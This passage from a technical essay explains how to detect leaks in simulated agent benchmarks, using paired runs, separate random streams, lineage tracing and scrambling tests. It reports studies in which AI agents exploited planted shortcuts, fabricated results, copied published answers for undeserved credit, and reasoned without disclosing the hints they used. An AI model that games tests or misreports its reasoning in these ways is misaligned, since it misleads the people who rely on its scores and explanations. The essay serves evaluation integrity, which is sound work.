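A probe needs many episodes to learn how a side channel relates to the hidden variable Z. Someone who controls the simulator can check for leaks more directly by running it twice with the same seed, changing only Z, and comparing everything the agent receives. Any difference outside the intended evidence is a possible leak.

### Moving the worn pump

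In the pump test, the designer lets the program draw the worn bay as usual, then overwrites the result with bay 3 in one run and bay 6 in the other. All other random numbers stay the same. Suppose a pump's alarm sounds when its random number, between 0 and 1, falls below 0.8 for a worn pump or 0.2 for a healthy one. Moving the fault changes the alarm in either bay only if that bay's number lies between 0.2 and 0.8, which has a probability of 0.6. The other six alarms can't change, and no identifier, timestamp or list position should change.

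At least one alarm changes in 84% of pairs (1 − 0.4²). In the other 16%, the agent should receive identical files in both runs. If no alarm ever changes, the designer has probably failed to move the fault, and the lack of other differences doesn't show that the files are free of leaks.

With the leaky identifiers, half of the seeds use the template that builds the worn pump last. In those pairs, number 8 moves from bay 3 to bay 6 along with the fault, so ten pairs would almost certainly expose the leak. Paired runs also make small leaks easier to find. For example, a probe needs 365 test episodes to detect the incomplete repair, which corresponds to using the old template in about 5% of episodes. With 31 pairs, there is an 80% chance that at least one differs.

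A difference between paired runs isn't always a leak. Suppose the log contains a code equal to the worn bay's number plus a random number from 1 to 8, wrapping around to 1 after 8. Moving the fault changes the code in every pair, but every code is equally likely for every bay, so an agent that can't see the random number learns nothing from the code about which bay is worn.

Some channels are also hard to compare. Real delays vary even between identical runs, so comparing them still requires repeated measurements, as in a constant-time test. If a language model writes the replies with Z in its prompt, changing Z may reword every sentence without revealing anything about Z.

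### Noninterference and covert channels

Paired runs test a property known in computer security as noninterference. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines one group of users as noninterfering with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. Formally, deleting the first group's commands from any sequence of commands must leave the second group's output unchanged. In a simulator, the choice of Z takes the place of the deleted commands, and the side channels take the place of the output.

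The agent's full view can't meet this requirement, because the alarms have to depend on which pump is worn. Goguen and Meseguer also exclude inferences that people can make from information they are allowed to have, and the ability to make such inferences is what a test of inference measures. A proof of noninterference covers every possible sequence of commands, whereas paired runs cover only the seeds the designer tries.

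*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes channels through which a program can leak data. A customer runs someone else's program on private data and wants to stop it from passing the data to the program's owner. Even if the program isn't allowed to send messages, it could signal one bit at a time by opening and closing a file, encode data in the bill for its services, or vary its use of the computer so that another program can detect the slowdown.

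Lampson called only the last kind covert, because nobody intended the system's load to carry information. Millen writes in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* that people now call both storage and timing channels covert, and describe hiding data in permitted messages as information hiding. In these terms, the counter that numbers the pumps is a storage channel, a slow reply is a timing channel, and a simulated patient's hint resembles information hiding.

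Millen recalls that he had just proved that an operating system's kernel satisfied a standard model of access control when a colleague explained that one process could signal to another by using up the disk quota. Lampson doubted that there was any rigorous way to identify every channel in a moderately complex system. A simulator's designer has an easier job in one respect, since the simulator isn't built to leak anything, but a list of known channels is no more likely to be complete.

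### When an extra random draw shifts the rest

Using the same seed is not enough to keep the other random numbers the same. Most programs take them from one fixed sequence, and each draw uses up the next number. Suppose only bay 3 has a filter, and the program draws a number for how clogged it is if that bay's pump is worn:

```
for bay in 1 to 8:
    if bay == 3 and worn_bay == 3:
        clogging = next random number
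    p = 0.8 if bay == worn_bay else 0.2
    alarm[bay] = (next random number < p)
new_ids = shuffle(1 to 8)                # uses the numbers that follow
```

The two runs then use the sequence differently:

| Purpose | Draws used, bay 3 worn | Draws used, bay 6 worn |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms in bays 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| Clogging | 3 | – |
| Alarm in bay 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Alarms in bays 4 to 8 | 5 to 9 | 4 to 8 |
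| Identifiers | 10 onward | 9 onward |

Alarms in healthy bays may now change, and most of the identifiers will change too. A real leak would be hard to spot among so many differences.

*Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) describes the same fault in simulated epidemics. If a vaccine prevents one person's infection, the program no longer draws an incubation time for that person. The next person's infection then depends on a different random number, although the vaccine has nothing to do with that person. Each run is still a valid sample by itself, but the comparison between the runs is wrong.

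For the same reason, an ordinary agent can learn nothing from the shift. But an agent that can predict the sequence, for instance because the seed is in the log, could check whether the identifiers match the numbers from draw 9 or from draw 10. It would then know whether the worn pump is in bay 3, even if the designer chose the worn bay with a separate secret draw.

A placebo run can reveal whether random numbers have shifted. Buffalo and colleagues add a vaccine with no effect, so any change in the results must come from such a shift. In the pump test, the designer can temporarily give worn pumps the same alarm probability as healthy ones, 0.2, and then move the fault. The alarms should then stay the same too, so the designer can compare whole files without deciding which differences belong to the evidence.

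### Separate random streams

The usual fix is to give each part of the generator its own sequence of random numbers, called a stream. In *Generating a Consistent Enterprise with Era by Eon*, Gruenbaum, Zavida and colleagues (2026) describe a program that invents a company and presents it through imitations of 66 business products. With a single stream, adding one attribute to the employees would have changed every customer name, ticket time and call transcript drawn later. They therefore divided the program into 21 subsystems and seeded each one's stream by combining the company's seed with a constant. Prospects who never became customers have their own stream because there are about ten of them per customer and they use more random numbers than anything else.

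Their purpose was to keep the data stable while programmers changed the code, but the same design also keeps a change in Z from spreading. If the alarms, the filter and the identifiers each had its own stream, the extra draw for clogging would affect nothing else.

Streams are only a partial fix, because an extra draw shifts every later draw in the same stream. Buffalo and colleagues instead compute each random number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "alarm, bay 5", so the order of the draws no longer matters. Gruenbaum and colleagues do this for individual values within a subsystem, such as each sales representative's number of calls. In *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024) report that keeping the random numbers aligned reduced the number of simulations needed for a given precision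 more than tenfold in some applications.

The label has to stay the same when Z changes, so "alarm, worn pump" would be a bad label. Choosing labels can also take judgment. If a patient in a simulated clinic sees a different health worker in the second run, the random number could be labeled by the appointment or by the patient and worker together. Buffalo and colleagues consider both choices coherent, but only labeling by appointment keeps the number the same in both runs.

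Separate streams also let the designer catch a leak that moving the fault would not reveal. In the variant of the pump test where wrong readings have an extra decimal place, suppose a random flag decides whether each reading is wrong. Moving the fault doesn't change the flags, so the extra decimal places stay where they were, even though the decimal places and readings together identify the worn pump. The designer can find this leak by keeping the worn bay the same and redrawing only the flags, which changes which readings have the extra decimal place.

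If a side channel never changes in either comparison, whatever the seed, it depends only on random numbers that are independent of the fault and its readings, so I(Z; C | E) is zero. A channel that does change may still be harmless, like the log line that repeats which alarms sounded.

### Creating side channels before the fault

The simplest way to keep Z out of the side channels is to create them before choosing Z:

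```
ids      = shuffle(1 to 8), from the identifier stream
times    = random times, from the time stream
worn_bay = random bay, from the fault stream

for bay in 1 to 8:
    p = 0.8 if bay == worn_bay else 0.2
    alarm[bay] = (random(seed, "alarm", bay) < p)

view = only the id, bay, time and alarm of each pump
sort view by id
send view after a fixed delay
```

Lampson proposed a similar principle, called masking, in which the customer, not the confined program, determines what goes into the bill and the other channels. In the code above, the part of the generator that uses Z has no say in the numbering, the order or the times. Each rule closes a particular route:

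| Rule | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|
| Assign identifiers after shuffling | A counter records the order in which the program created the pumps |
| Sort by a neutral key | Creation order, or a condition column that someone later deleted, puts the worn pump last |
| Draw times independently of Z | The worn pump has today's date and the healthy pumps have old ones |
| Release replies on a fixed schedule | Extra calculations for the worn pump delay its readings |
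| Copy only permitted fields | A field that a programmer adds for debugging reaches the agent automatically |

Gruenbaum and colleagues measure every date backward from one fixed day instead of using the computer's clock. This also lets them generate an identical company a year later.

A list of permitted fields is safer than a list of forbidden ones because a field that someone forgets to list stays hidden. Trashchenkov (2026), in *Power Systems Agent Benchmark*, fixes the format of each task in advance, removes the answer key and the scoring code, and runs the agent in a sandbox with no path back to them. Simply telling the agent not to look at these files would not protect them, because it could ignore the instruction. However, the list restricts only which fields the agent gets, not what they contain, so the value of a permitted identifier can still reveal Z.

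Random values can also prevent lucky guesses. *DreamBench-SWE* (Singh, 2026) tests whether software agents remember things from earlier sessions, such as a marker that future code must contain. The markers come from a cryptographic random generator, so an agent can't work them out from its knowledge of programming. Even so, agents without memory passed 21 of 180 tests in a later run, compared with 82 for agents with a word-for-word record. In the original version, two of the ten task categories failed a check that agents without memory score low enough to leave room for improvement.

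### Tracing where a value came from

When a generator is too large to rewrite, a designer can trace the origin of each field instead. Bao and colleagues do this in *LeakBench*, their test of agents that predict hospital deaths. Every original column is labeled 1 if its value is available at the time of the prediction and 0 if it isn't. A column computed from others gets the lowest label among its sources, so a risk score that uses the length of the stay can't have a higher label than the length of the stay itself. A computed column with no declared sources fails automatically.

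Bao and colleagues compared this lineage check with a filter that looks for suspicious column names. In ten runs with the original names, both methods caught the leak every time. They then renamed the columns, using either codes such as "f_01" or harmless-sounding descriptions, such as "severity_index" for the length of the stay. The name filter caught the leak in 0 of 10 runs, while the lineage check still caught it in all 10, because renaming a column doesn't change where its values came from. When a leaking column was folded into a new "composite_risk" score, the name filter missed the leak and the lineage check caught it.

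The check relies on honest declarations. When the researchers falsely declared that a leaking column came only from clean sources, the column passed. The check also misses leaks in preprocessing that an agent does in its own code, such as rescaling each value by an average over all patients, unless the agent declares the result as a new column. If the original labels are wrong, the check repeats the error.

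A designer could trace a simulator's fields in the same way, by marking Z and everything computed from it and allowing marked values only in the evidence. But this wouldn't catch the leaky pump identifiers, because they are computed only from the counter, and the worn bay affects only the order in which the program creates the pumps. Paired runs would catch this leak because they compare results, regardless of how the information reached them.

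Tracing could also follow every branch and loop, but then it tends to flag too much. Millen notes that early tools of this kind often reported channels that didn't exist, called "formal flows".

### Pairs that should differ and pairs that should not

Pairs can also test whether a system responds to the hidden variable when it should. *State World Models* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 50 pairs for video generation models. The two cases in each pair have the same first frame, action and rules but differ in a hidden value, so they require different endings. For example, a chest should open only if the player has the key. The researchers checked each first frame for visual cues that might reveal the hidden value.

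A pair counts as correct only if both videos have the right ending. A model that always opens the chest would be right in half of the individual cases but in none of the pairs. When the prompts gave the rules but not the required endings, the best of 11 video models got 32% of pairs right. Stating the endings raised that model's score to 64%. Adding a separate program that works out the result and then guides the same video model raised it to 92%. The low scores show that a convincing video of the chest opening is weak evidence that the model's output depended on the key.

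Sequence models, such as language models, provide a case where the two outputs must be identical. A model that predicts the next word should process each position in a text using only the word there and those before it. Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *The Mask Is Not the Model*, run a model on two texts that differ only in the last token (a word or part of a word), which plays the role of Z, and compare the model's internal values at every earlier position. Any difference means that information from later in the text is leaking backward.

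This test identified the exact layer of all 192 faults planted across eight models. The common practice of inspecting attention masks, the settings that are supposed to block later words, found none. In a comparison on 96 faults, a test that looked only at the model's final output detected all of them but couldn't locate any. In a simulator, if both runs recorded their intermediate values, the first difference outside the evidence would similarly point to the part of the code responsible.

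Kim and colleagues also found a real leak in two released models, Zamba2 and Nemotron-H, which process text in chunks. The leak crosses chunk boundaries, at 256 and 128 tokens, so the 48-token texts used in most of the tests would have missed it. Paired simulator episodes likewise need to be long enough to include rare events, restarts and error messages. The researchers also accept a clean result only if the test has detected planted faults in the same loaded model, since a model may show no differences simply because it didn't load properly.

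### Realism and cues that shuffling cannot remove

Randomizing a side channel can make the simulated world less realistic. In the invented companies of Gruenbaum and colleagues, 78% of events happen during business hours, and activity rises toward the end of each quarter. Spreading the events evenly over the day would destroy this pattern for no benefit. The designer can keep it by drawing times from the same realistic distribution whatever the value of Z.

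Randomizing can also remove evidence the agent is supposed to use. In these companies, customers with unresolved urgent tickets are less likely to renew. If Z is which customer will leave, the tickets are legitimate evidence, and making them independent of Z would leave the agent with less to infer from. The designer therefore has to decide what belongs to E before applying any of the rules.

Other cues come from the task itself. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies logic puzzles called SimpleLogic. Each puzzle lists facts ("Alice is smart") and rules ("If smart, evil") and asks whether a statement about Alice follows. Adding a rule can never undo a proof, so puzzles with more rules tend to have more provable statements. In one of the paper's datasets, the answer was "true" in 49.9% of puzzles with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80.

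They trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on these puzzles, then discarded examples until the number of rules no longer predicted the answer in puzzles with up to 80 rules. This required generating ten times as many puzzles. On puzzles from a different generator that needed six steps of reasoning, the trained model's accuracy rose from 57.3% to 68.1%, so the cue had hindered learning to reason.

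Removing several cues together quickly becomes expensive. The figures below are for one group of puzzles, which gets narrower with each added cue:

| Cues removed | Answer is "true" | Data needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Number of facts | 90.8% | 5.5 times as much |
| And average rule length | 97.5% | 20 times |
| And number of rules | 99.1% | 55.6 times |

If the answer to 99.1% of the puzzles in a group is "true", a balanced set can keep only the 0.9% that are "false" and an equal number of "true" ones, or 1.8% of the group.

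Current models are far stronger than BERT and may not need such cues, but the cues come from logic and will be there for any model. Paired runs can't remove them, because the facts and rules fully determine the answer, so Z can't change unless the puzzle does. The number of rules also isn't a leak under the definition I(Z; C | E) > 0, because anyone who has read the puzzle already knows it.

A designer can avoid some of the drawbacks by writing puzzles in pairs. The second puzzle changes one rule so that the answer flips, but keeps the number of facts, the number of rules and their average length the same. This removes the three cues in the table, but not cues that nobody has identified.

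## Showing that an agent used the evidence and not the leak

Probes and paired runs can show that a simulator leaks, but not whether a particular agent used the leak. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates exposure (the test makes a shortcut available), use (the agent takes it) and effect (the agent's score overstates its ability).

The audit method HackDetect found runs in which agents had access to leaked information but didn't use it. In one programming task, the expected results were in a folder the agent could open, but it wrote a genuine program without looking there. Other agents read a held-out file but submitted work that didn't draw on it. HackDetect also found a misleading score in a run where the agent had exploited nothing. The agent stopped before writing anything in a summarizing task and still got full marks.

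Shao and colleagues measure the effect as the score with the shortcut minus the score on the same task without it. On the pump test, the difference is 44 points for an agent that always names the highest number (56.25% against 12.5%). It is 21 points for an agent that reads the alarms and breaks ties toward the highest number, and about −13 for an equally skilled agent that breaks ties toward the lowest. The leak is 0.53 bits in every case, so its effect on a score can't be inferred from its size alone.

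### Scrambling the identifiers

The decisive experiment is to keep the alarms and the worn bay as they are and deal out the numbers 1 to 8 again at random. An agent that only reads identifiers falls to chance, while an ideal reasoner who uses only the alarms stays at 42.1%. The table adds two agents that are harder to classify and two further experiments:

| Agent | Leaky numbers | Scrambled numbers | Highest number never worn | Leaky numbers, alarms from another episode |
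|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the highest number | 56.25% | 12.5% | 0% | 56.25% |
| Names the highest number in 60% of episodes, otherwise guesses | 38.75% | 12.5% | 5% | 38.75% |
| Reads the alarms, breaks ties at random | 42.1% | 42.1% | 42.1% | 12.5% |
| Reads the alarms, breaks ties by highest number | 63.2% | 42.1% | 36.1% | 22.1% |

On the leaky test, the second agent looks like a slightly less skilled version of the third. Comparing scores with the ceiling would not flag the second agent. Scrambling distinguishes the two after about 11 episodes, by the same calculation that gave 365 episodes for the incomplete repair.

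The third column gives scores on a conflict test, in which the leak always points to a wrong answer. This test is most informative for the last agent, which scores the same as the ideal reasoner on scrambled numbers because scrambling stops its habit from helping but doesn't remove it. The conflict test lowers that agent's score by six points, a drop that would take about 410 episodes to detect.

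A paired version is much quicker. The designer takes an episode in which exactly two pumps' alarms sounded and runs it twice, swapping which of the two pumps has the higher number. The designer then checks whether the agent's answer follows the higher number. An agent that breaks ties at random would follow it in both runs a quarter of the time, and would do so for five pairs in a row about once in 1,000 tries.

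A conflict test creates a leak of its own, because an agent that notices the pattern can rule out one pump and reach 45.9%. The designer should therefore mix conflict episodes with ordinary ones and not tell the agent which answers were right.

### Changing the evidence

An agent that ignores the identifiers might still be using something other than the alarms. The reverse test keeps the side channels and changes the evidence. In the last column of the table, the agent gets alarms from an unrelated episode. The ideal reasoner falls to chance, while the identifier reader performs as well as before. In a more precise version, the designer takes an episode in which only bay 3's alarm sounded, moves the alarm to bay 6, and checks that the agent's answer moves too.

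With language models, this test needs a control, because almost any change to a prompt can change the answer. In *What Is This Memory Useful For?*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) had a model answer questions with and without a stored memory, such as a web page that an agent had visited earlier, and controlled for other changes by keeping the surrounding text identical.

In one comparison, adding a memory that seemed to contain the needed information raised the share of correct answers from 15.6% to 50.0%. Adding a matched memory without that information changed the share from 14.3% to 11.9%. These groups had only 32 and 42 pairs, but relevant memories also did better in a larger comparison.

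Even so, a memory paired with a random question turned a wrong answer into a right one in 11.8% of the pairs where that was possible. Moving a memory to another position changed about 10% of the labels for whether it had helped, hurt or made no difference. For the pumps, a suitable control is to list the same readings in a different order, which should not change the answer. If reordering changes the answer nearly as often as moving the alarm does, the agent's response to the alarm is weak evidence that it used the alarm.

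Yang and colleagues also test their safeguards by planting defects. For example, the model that writes a memory must never see the later question, because it could then copy the answer into the memory. They break this rule on purpose and require the check to detect the violation.

### How readily agents take shortcuts

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) planted shortcuts in three synthetic data tasks and gave the tasks to seven agents, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each agent wrote a program to predict a number or a label and tried to get the best score on a public test set. The study then scored the program on hidden data without the shortcut. On average, two AI judges found that the submitted program relied on a shortcut in 57.1% of runs.

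The task with the highest rate, 82.5%, closely resembles the leaky pumps. Each row of data carries an identifier for its source, such as a user or device, and the value to predict is

y = signal from the measurements + offset of the source + noise

The measurements contain no information about the offset. But the same sources appear in the training and public test data, so an agent can look up the average value for each identifier. All the sources in the hidden data are new, so the lookup fails there. The lowest rate, 16.3%, came from a task where every label was decided by a coin toss, so there was nothing to learn.

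Shortcut rates ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Kimi's rate was low partly because it recorded no experiments in some runs. In the others, it took shortcuts 46.8% of the time. A rule against shortcuts reduced the overall rate by only 6.2 percentage points. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%, but DeepSeek V4 Pro took shortcuts more often with the rule.

In preliminary experiments for *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li and colleagues found that agents rarely cheated when the instructions forbade it. The results may differ because the two teams counted different things. The cheating Li and colleagues saw was mostly deliberate, such as fabricating results, whereas the BaitBench judges also counted programs that ordinary optimization had led to rely on a shortcut. The 57.1% therefore measures how often shortcuts were used, not intent. The agents are also several releases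 old.

HackDetect looked for shortcuts that nobody had planted, in 2,385 recorded runs from 15 benchmarks. In Frontier Science, a set of research problems, 67.0% of passing runs got undeserved credit, mostly by finding the source paper and copying its solution. But the 66.7% reported for AutoLab is the share of tasks that contained a shortcut (24 of 36), and in several of those the agent did the work honestly. Five sets of runs had no positive case, and five others contained only runs that had already looked suspicious, so an average over all the sets would mean little.

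Shao and colleagues could measure the effect on the score in five cases. It ranged from 0.447 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 0.447 is the difference in score between Frontier Science runs that closely matched the source paper and the rest, so it may partly reflect other differences between those runs.

A cleaner case is an ordering leak in a causal discovery task, studied in a purpose-built probe. The generator listed the variables in causal order. An agent that let only earlier variables cause later ones raised its score from 0.018 to 0.639, and shuffling the variables removes that gain. Such leaks accounted for only 7 of the 352 misleading runs in the audits with complete records, compared with 303 in which the answer was already public. But Shao and colleagues rate generator leaks among the hardest to detect, because the submitted code looks like a reasonable modeling choice, so the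 true share may be higher.

An agent with access to a leak doesn't always use it. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), all four agent benchmarks the developers used were open to shortcuts. They removed one kind of leak, left web search available, and found no significant use of shortcuts in their models' runs.

### What logs reveal

Audits of whether an agent used a leak often rely on an AI system that reads the agent's log. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) compared such scanners with human graders. A scanner based on GPT-5.4, looking for agents that had access to the answer, flagged 70% of the logs that the graders considered violations and 16% of the others. If 5% of logs contain a violation, about four in five of its flags would be false. A scanner based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave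 fewer false alarms but found only 42% of the violations.

The human grades are imperfect too, because the graders had seen the scanners' output and could have missed violations. Still, the scanners found real problems, including tasks in one benchmark where the agent could read the answer in the code for a plot without running the analysis.

A scan that finds no violations is strong evidence only if it covers many logs. Suppose a scanner detects half of all violations and the true rate is 5%. Each log then has a 2.5% chance of producing a correct flag, and the chance of getting no correct flags in 120 logs is 0.975¹²⁰, or about 5%. Mohl and colleagues therefore recommend scanning about 120 logs before ruling out a rate that high.

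Evidence of cheating can also be sparse within a log. In a collection of 169 cheating runs that Li and colleagues assembled, the median run had 264 commands, only one of which was part of the cheating. Simple text searches, on the other hand, can flag harmless text. The 348 false alarms in the *AppSci-Bench* scan included matches on "ground truth", a phrase agents had used for test cases they made up themselves.

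*OWE-Bench* (2026) counts an attempt to exploit a test only when the agent's commands show it. This is sensible when a shortcut requires a command, but in the pump test the agent receives the numbers and alarms together and replies with a bay, so the log looks the same whether it used the numbers or the alarms. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes planted shortcuts whose use a program can check, which solves this problem for the planted shortcuts but not for accidental leaks.

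Auditing the benchmark itself requires no agent logs. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built an AI auditor called BenchJack that inspects a benchmark before any agent runs. It found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and achieved near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a task. Many of the flaws are in the grader rather than in what the agent sees. The flaws show that these benchmarks can be exploited, but a published score on one of them may still have been earned honestly. Repairs made with BenchJack reduced the share of exploitable tasks on four of the benchmarks from nearly 100% to under 10%.

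### An agent's own explanation

A model's later comments about disguised column names are weak evidence of whether it used the leak, and so is the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. If a model writes that it chose a pump for its number, that is a good reason to run a scrambling test, but a model that mentions only the alarms may still have used the number.

*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes an experiment in which models received hints to the answer and disclosed using them in well under 20% of cases. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) reports tests of older models. When GPT-4o departed from a source document, its reasoning most often discussed the document's structure without mentioning the departure.

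BaitBench seems to show the opposite. In runs that both judges counted as cheating, six of the seven agents showed awareness of the shortcut at least 88% of the time. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that may explain this, since they suggest that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to complete the task. A BaitBench agent had to write a program for its shortcut. An agent can name the highest of eight numbers without writing any steps, so it is less likely to mention that shortcut in its reasoning.

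Checking the explanation against the facts doesn't help much either. On the leaky test, the highest-numbered pump has sounded its alarm in 54% of episodes, so an agent that always names that pump could truthfully cite the alarm in those episodes.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) explains why such a match proves little. Information from the prompt can reach the answer through the written reasoning or bypass it, and the reasoning may fit the answer perfectly either way. To find out whether the answer depends on the reasoning, a researcher has to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of such tests, so a designer can't look up how a current model does on them.

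### From a correct answer to a claim about inference

A correct answer is evidence that an agent inferred Z only to the extent that a correct answer would be less likely under other explanations. On the repaired pump test, the ideal reasoner is right with probability 0.421 and a guesser with probability 0.125, so one correct answer favors inference over guessing by 3.4 to 1.

On the leaky test, an agent that reads the identifier is right with probability 0.5625. A correct answer favors identifier reading over honest inference by 1.3 to one, and only wrong answers favor honest inference. A score of 50 out of 100 is about equally likely under either.

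Running more episodes of the leaky test wouldn't necessarily show whether an agent used the evidence. An agent that names the highest number in about 68% of episodes and guesses in the rest has an expected score of 42.1%, the same as the ideal reasoner, so total scores can't distinguish the two, however long the test. With scrambled numbers, 8 correct answers out of 20 favor inference from the evidence over both guessing and identifier reading by about 117 to one. In a conflict test, a single correct answer rules out an agent that always names the highest number.

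Scrambling the identifiers rules out only explanations that depend on them. The agent might still be using another leak, such as the order of the log, which the designer would have to scramble separately.

The agent might instead follow a fixed rule such as "pick a pump whose alarm sounded", which scores the full 42.1% without any understanding of probability. To test for this, the designer can describe a plant in which worn pumps sound the alarm with probability 0.2 and healthy ones with probability 0.8, and generate the readings to match. The best choice is now a silent pump, and the ceiling is still 42.1%, but the fixed rule scores only 3.1%. An agent that passes the scrambling and reverse tests but fails this one used the evidence but didn't reason from the probabilities it was given.

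### Inference from identifiers

A skeptic could object that reading an identifier is also inference. An agent that studies solved episodes and concludes that the pump with the highest number is usually the worn one has learned something true from data. Probability theory does not distinguish between E and C, and the best possible agent uses both. BaitBench partly supports this objection. In half of the runs, nobody told the agents to avoid shortcuts, and a statistician predicting new values for the same devices would certainly use each device's past average.

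This is right, but the inference is about the generator. A score of 56.25% therefore gives no reason to expect that the agent could find a worn pump in a plant with arbitrary numbers.

The score doesn't even prove that the agent learned the pattern, because an agent with a fixed preference for high numbers does equally well. To tell the two apart, the designer can reverse the leak, so that the worn pump has the lowest number in half of the episodes, and provide new solved examples. An agent that learns from examples will switch and score 56.25% again, while one with the fixed preference will score 6.25%. If the agent switches, the results still support the claim that it can discover regularities in records, despite the leak.

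### Leaks in real environments

Real environments contain many clues that a strict test designer would remove, such as bug reports that name the faulty file. An assistant that ignored these clues would be worse at its job. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (2026), which tests whether coding agents find the right files, excludes exact file paths, finished fixes and similar giveaways but keeps the clues that programmers normally have.

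Clues in real systems justify a clue in a simulator only if both work the same way. In the simulator, the worn pump gets the highest number because of how a programmer wrote a template. In a real plant, the highest serial numbers would probably belong to the newest pumps, which are the least likely to be worn. An agent that relied on the simulator's pattern would then do worse than chance, as sorting by variance did on the Danube.

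A claim about performance in the field can still hold if someone has shown that the clue is equally strong there and counts it as part of E, as with the scale of variables. A second score with the clue scrambled is still worth reporting, so that users whose plants number their pumps differently know what to expect.

### Rankings under a leak

Someone choosing between two agents may care only about which is better, and a leak that helps both equally doesn't change that. HindAudit found that rankings stayed nearly the same even though scores were inflated. On Frontier Science, HackDetect found undeserved credit in 65.0% of one model's passing runs and 69.7% of another's, a gap too small to conclude that the rates differ.

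However, this works only if the agents use the leak about equally, and in BaitBench they didn't. The identifier reader beat the ideal reasoner on the leaky pumps but lost badly when the numbers were scrambled. Comparing an old agent with its successor is especially risky, because the new one may have improved mainly at finding leaks.

Even a stable ranking doesn't support claims about the level of a score, such as that an agent has reached human performance or is within five points of the ceiling.

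To find out whether a ranking held, one needs clean scores for the same agents. If the leak is fully understood, a designer can sometimes calculate them from the old results without running the agents again. The leaky pump test contains too many episodes in which the worn pump has the highest number, but within each kind of episode, everything else is as it would be in a clean test. The designer can therefore score the two kinds separately and weight them as a clean generator would:

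clean score = 1/8 × (score when the worn pump has the highest number) + 7/8 × (score when it doesn't)

For the identifier reader, this gives 1/8 × 100% + 7/8 × 0%, or 12.5%. For the agent that breaks ties by the highest number, it gives 1/8 × 84.2% + 7/8 × 36.1%, or 42.1%. The correction assumes that the agent didn't learn the pattern during the test. It can't be made if the worn pump always has the highest number, because the old results then contain no episodes of the second kind.
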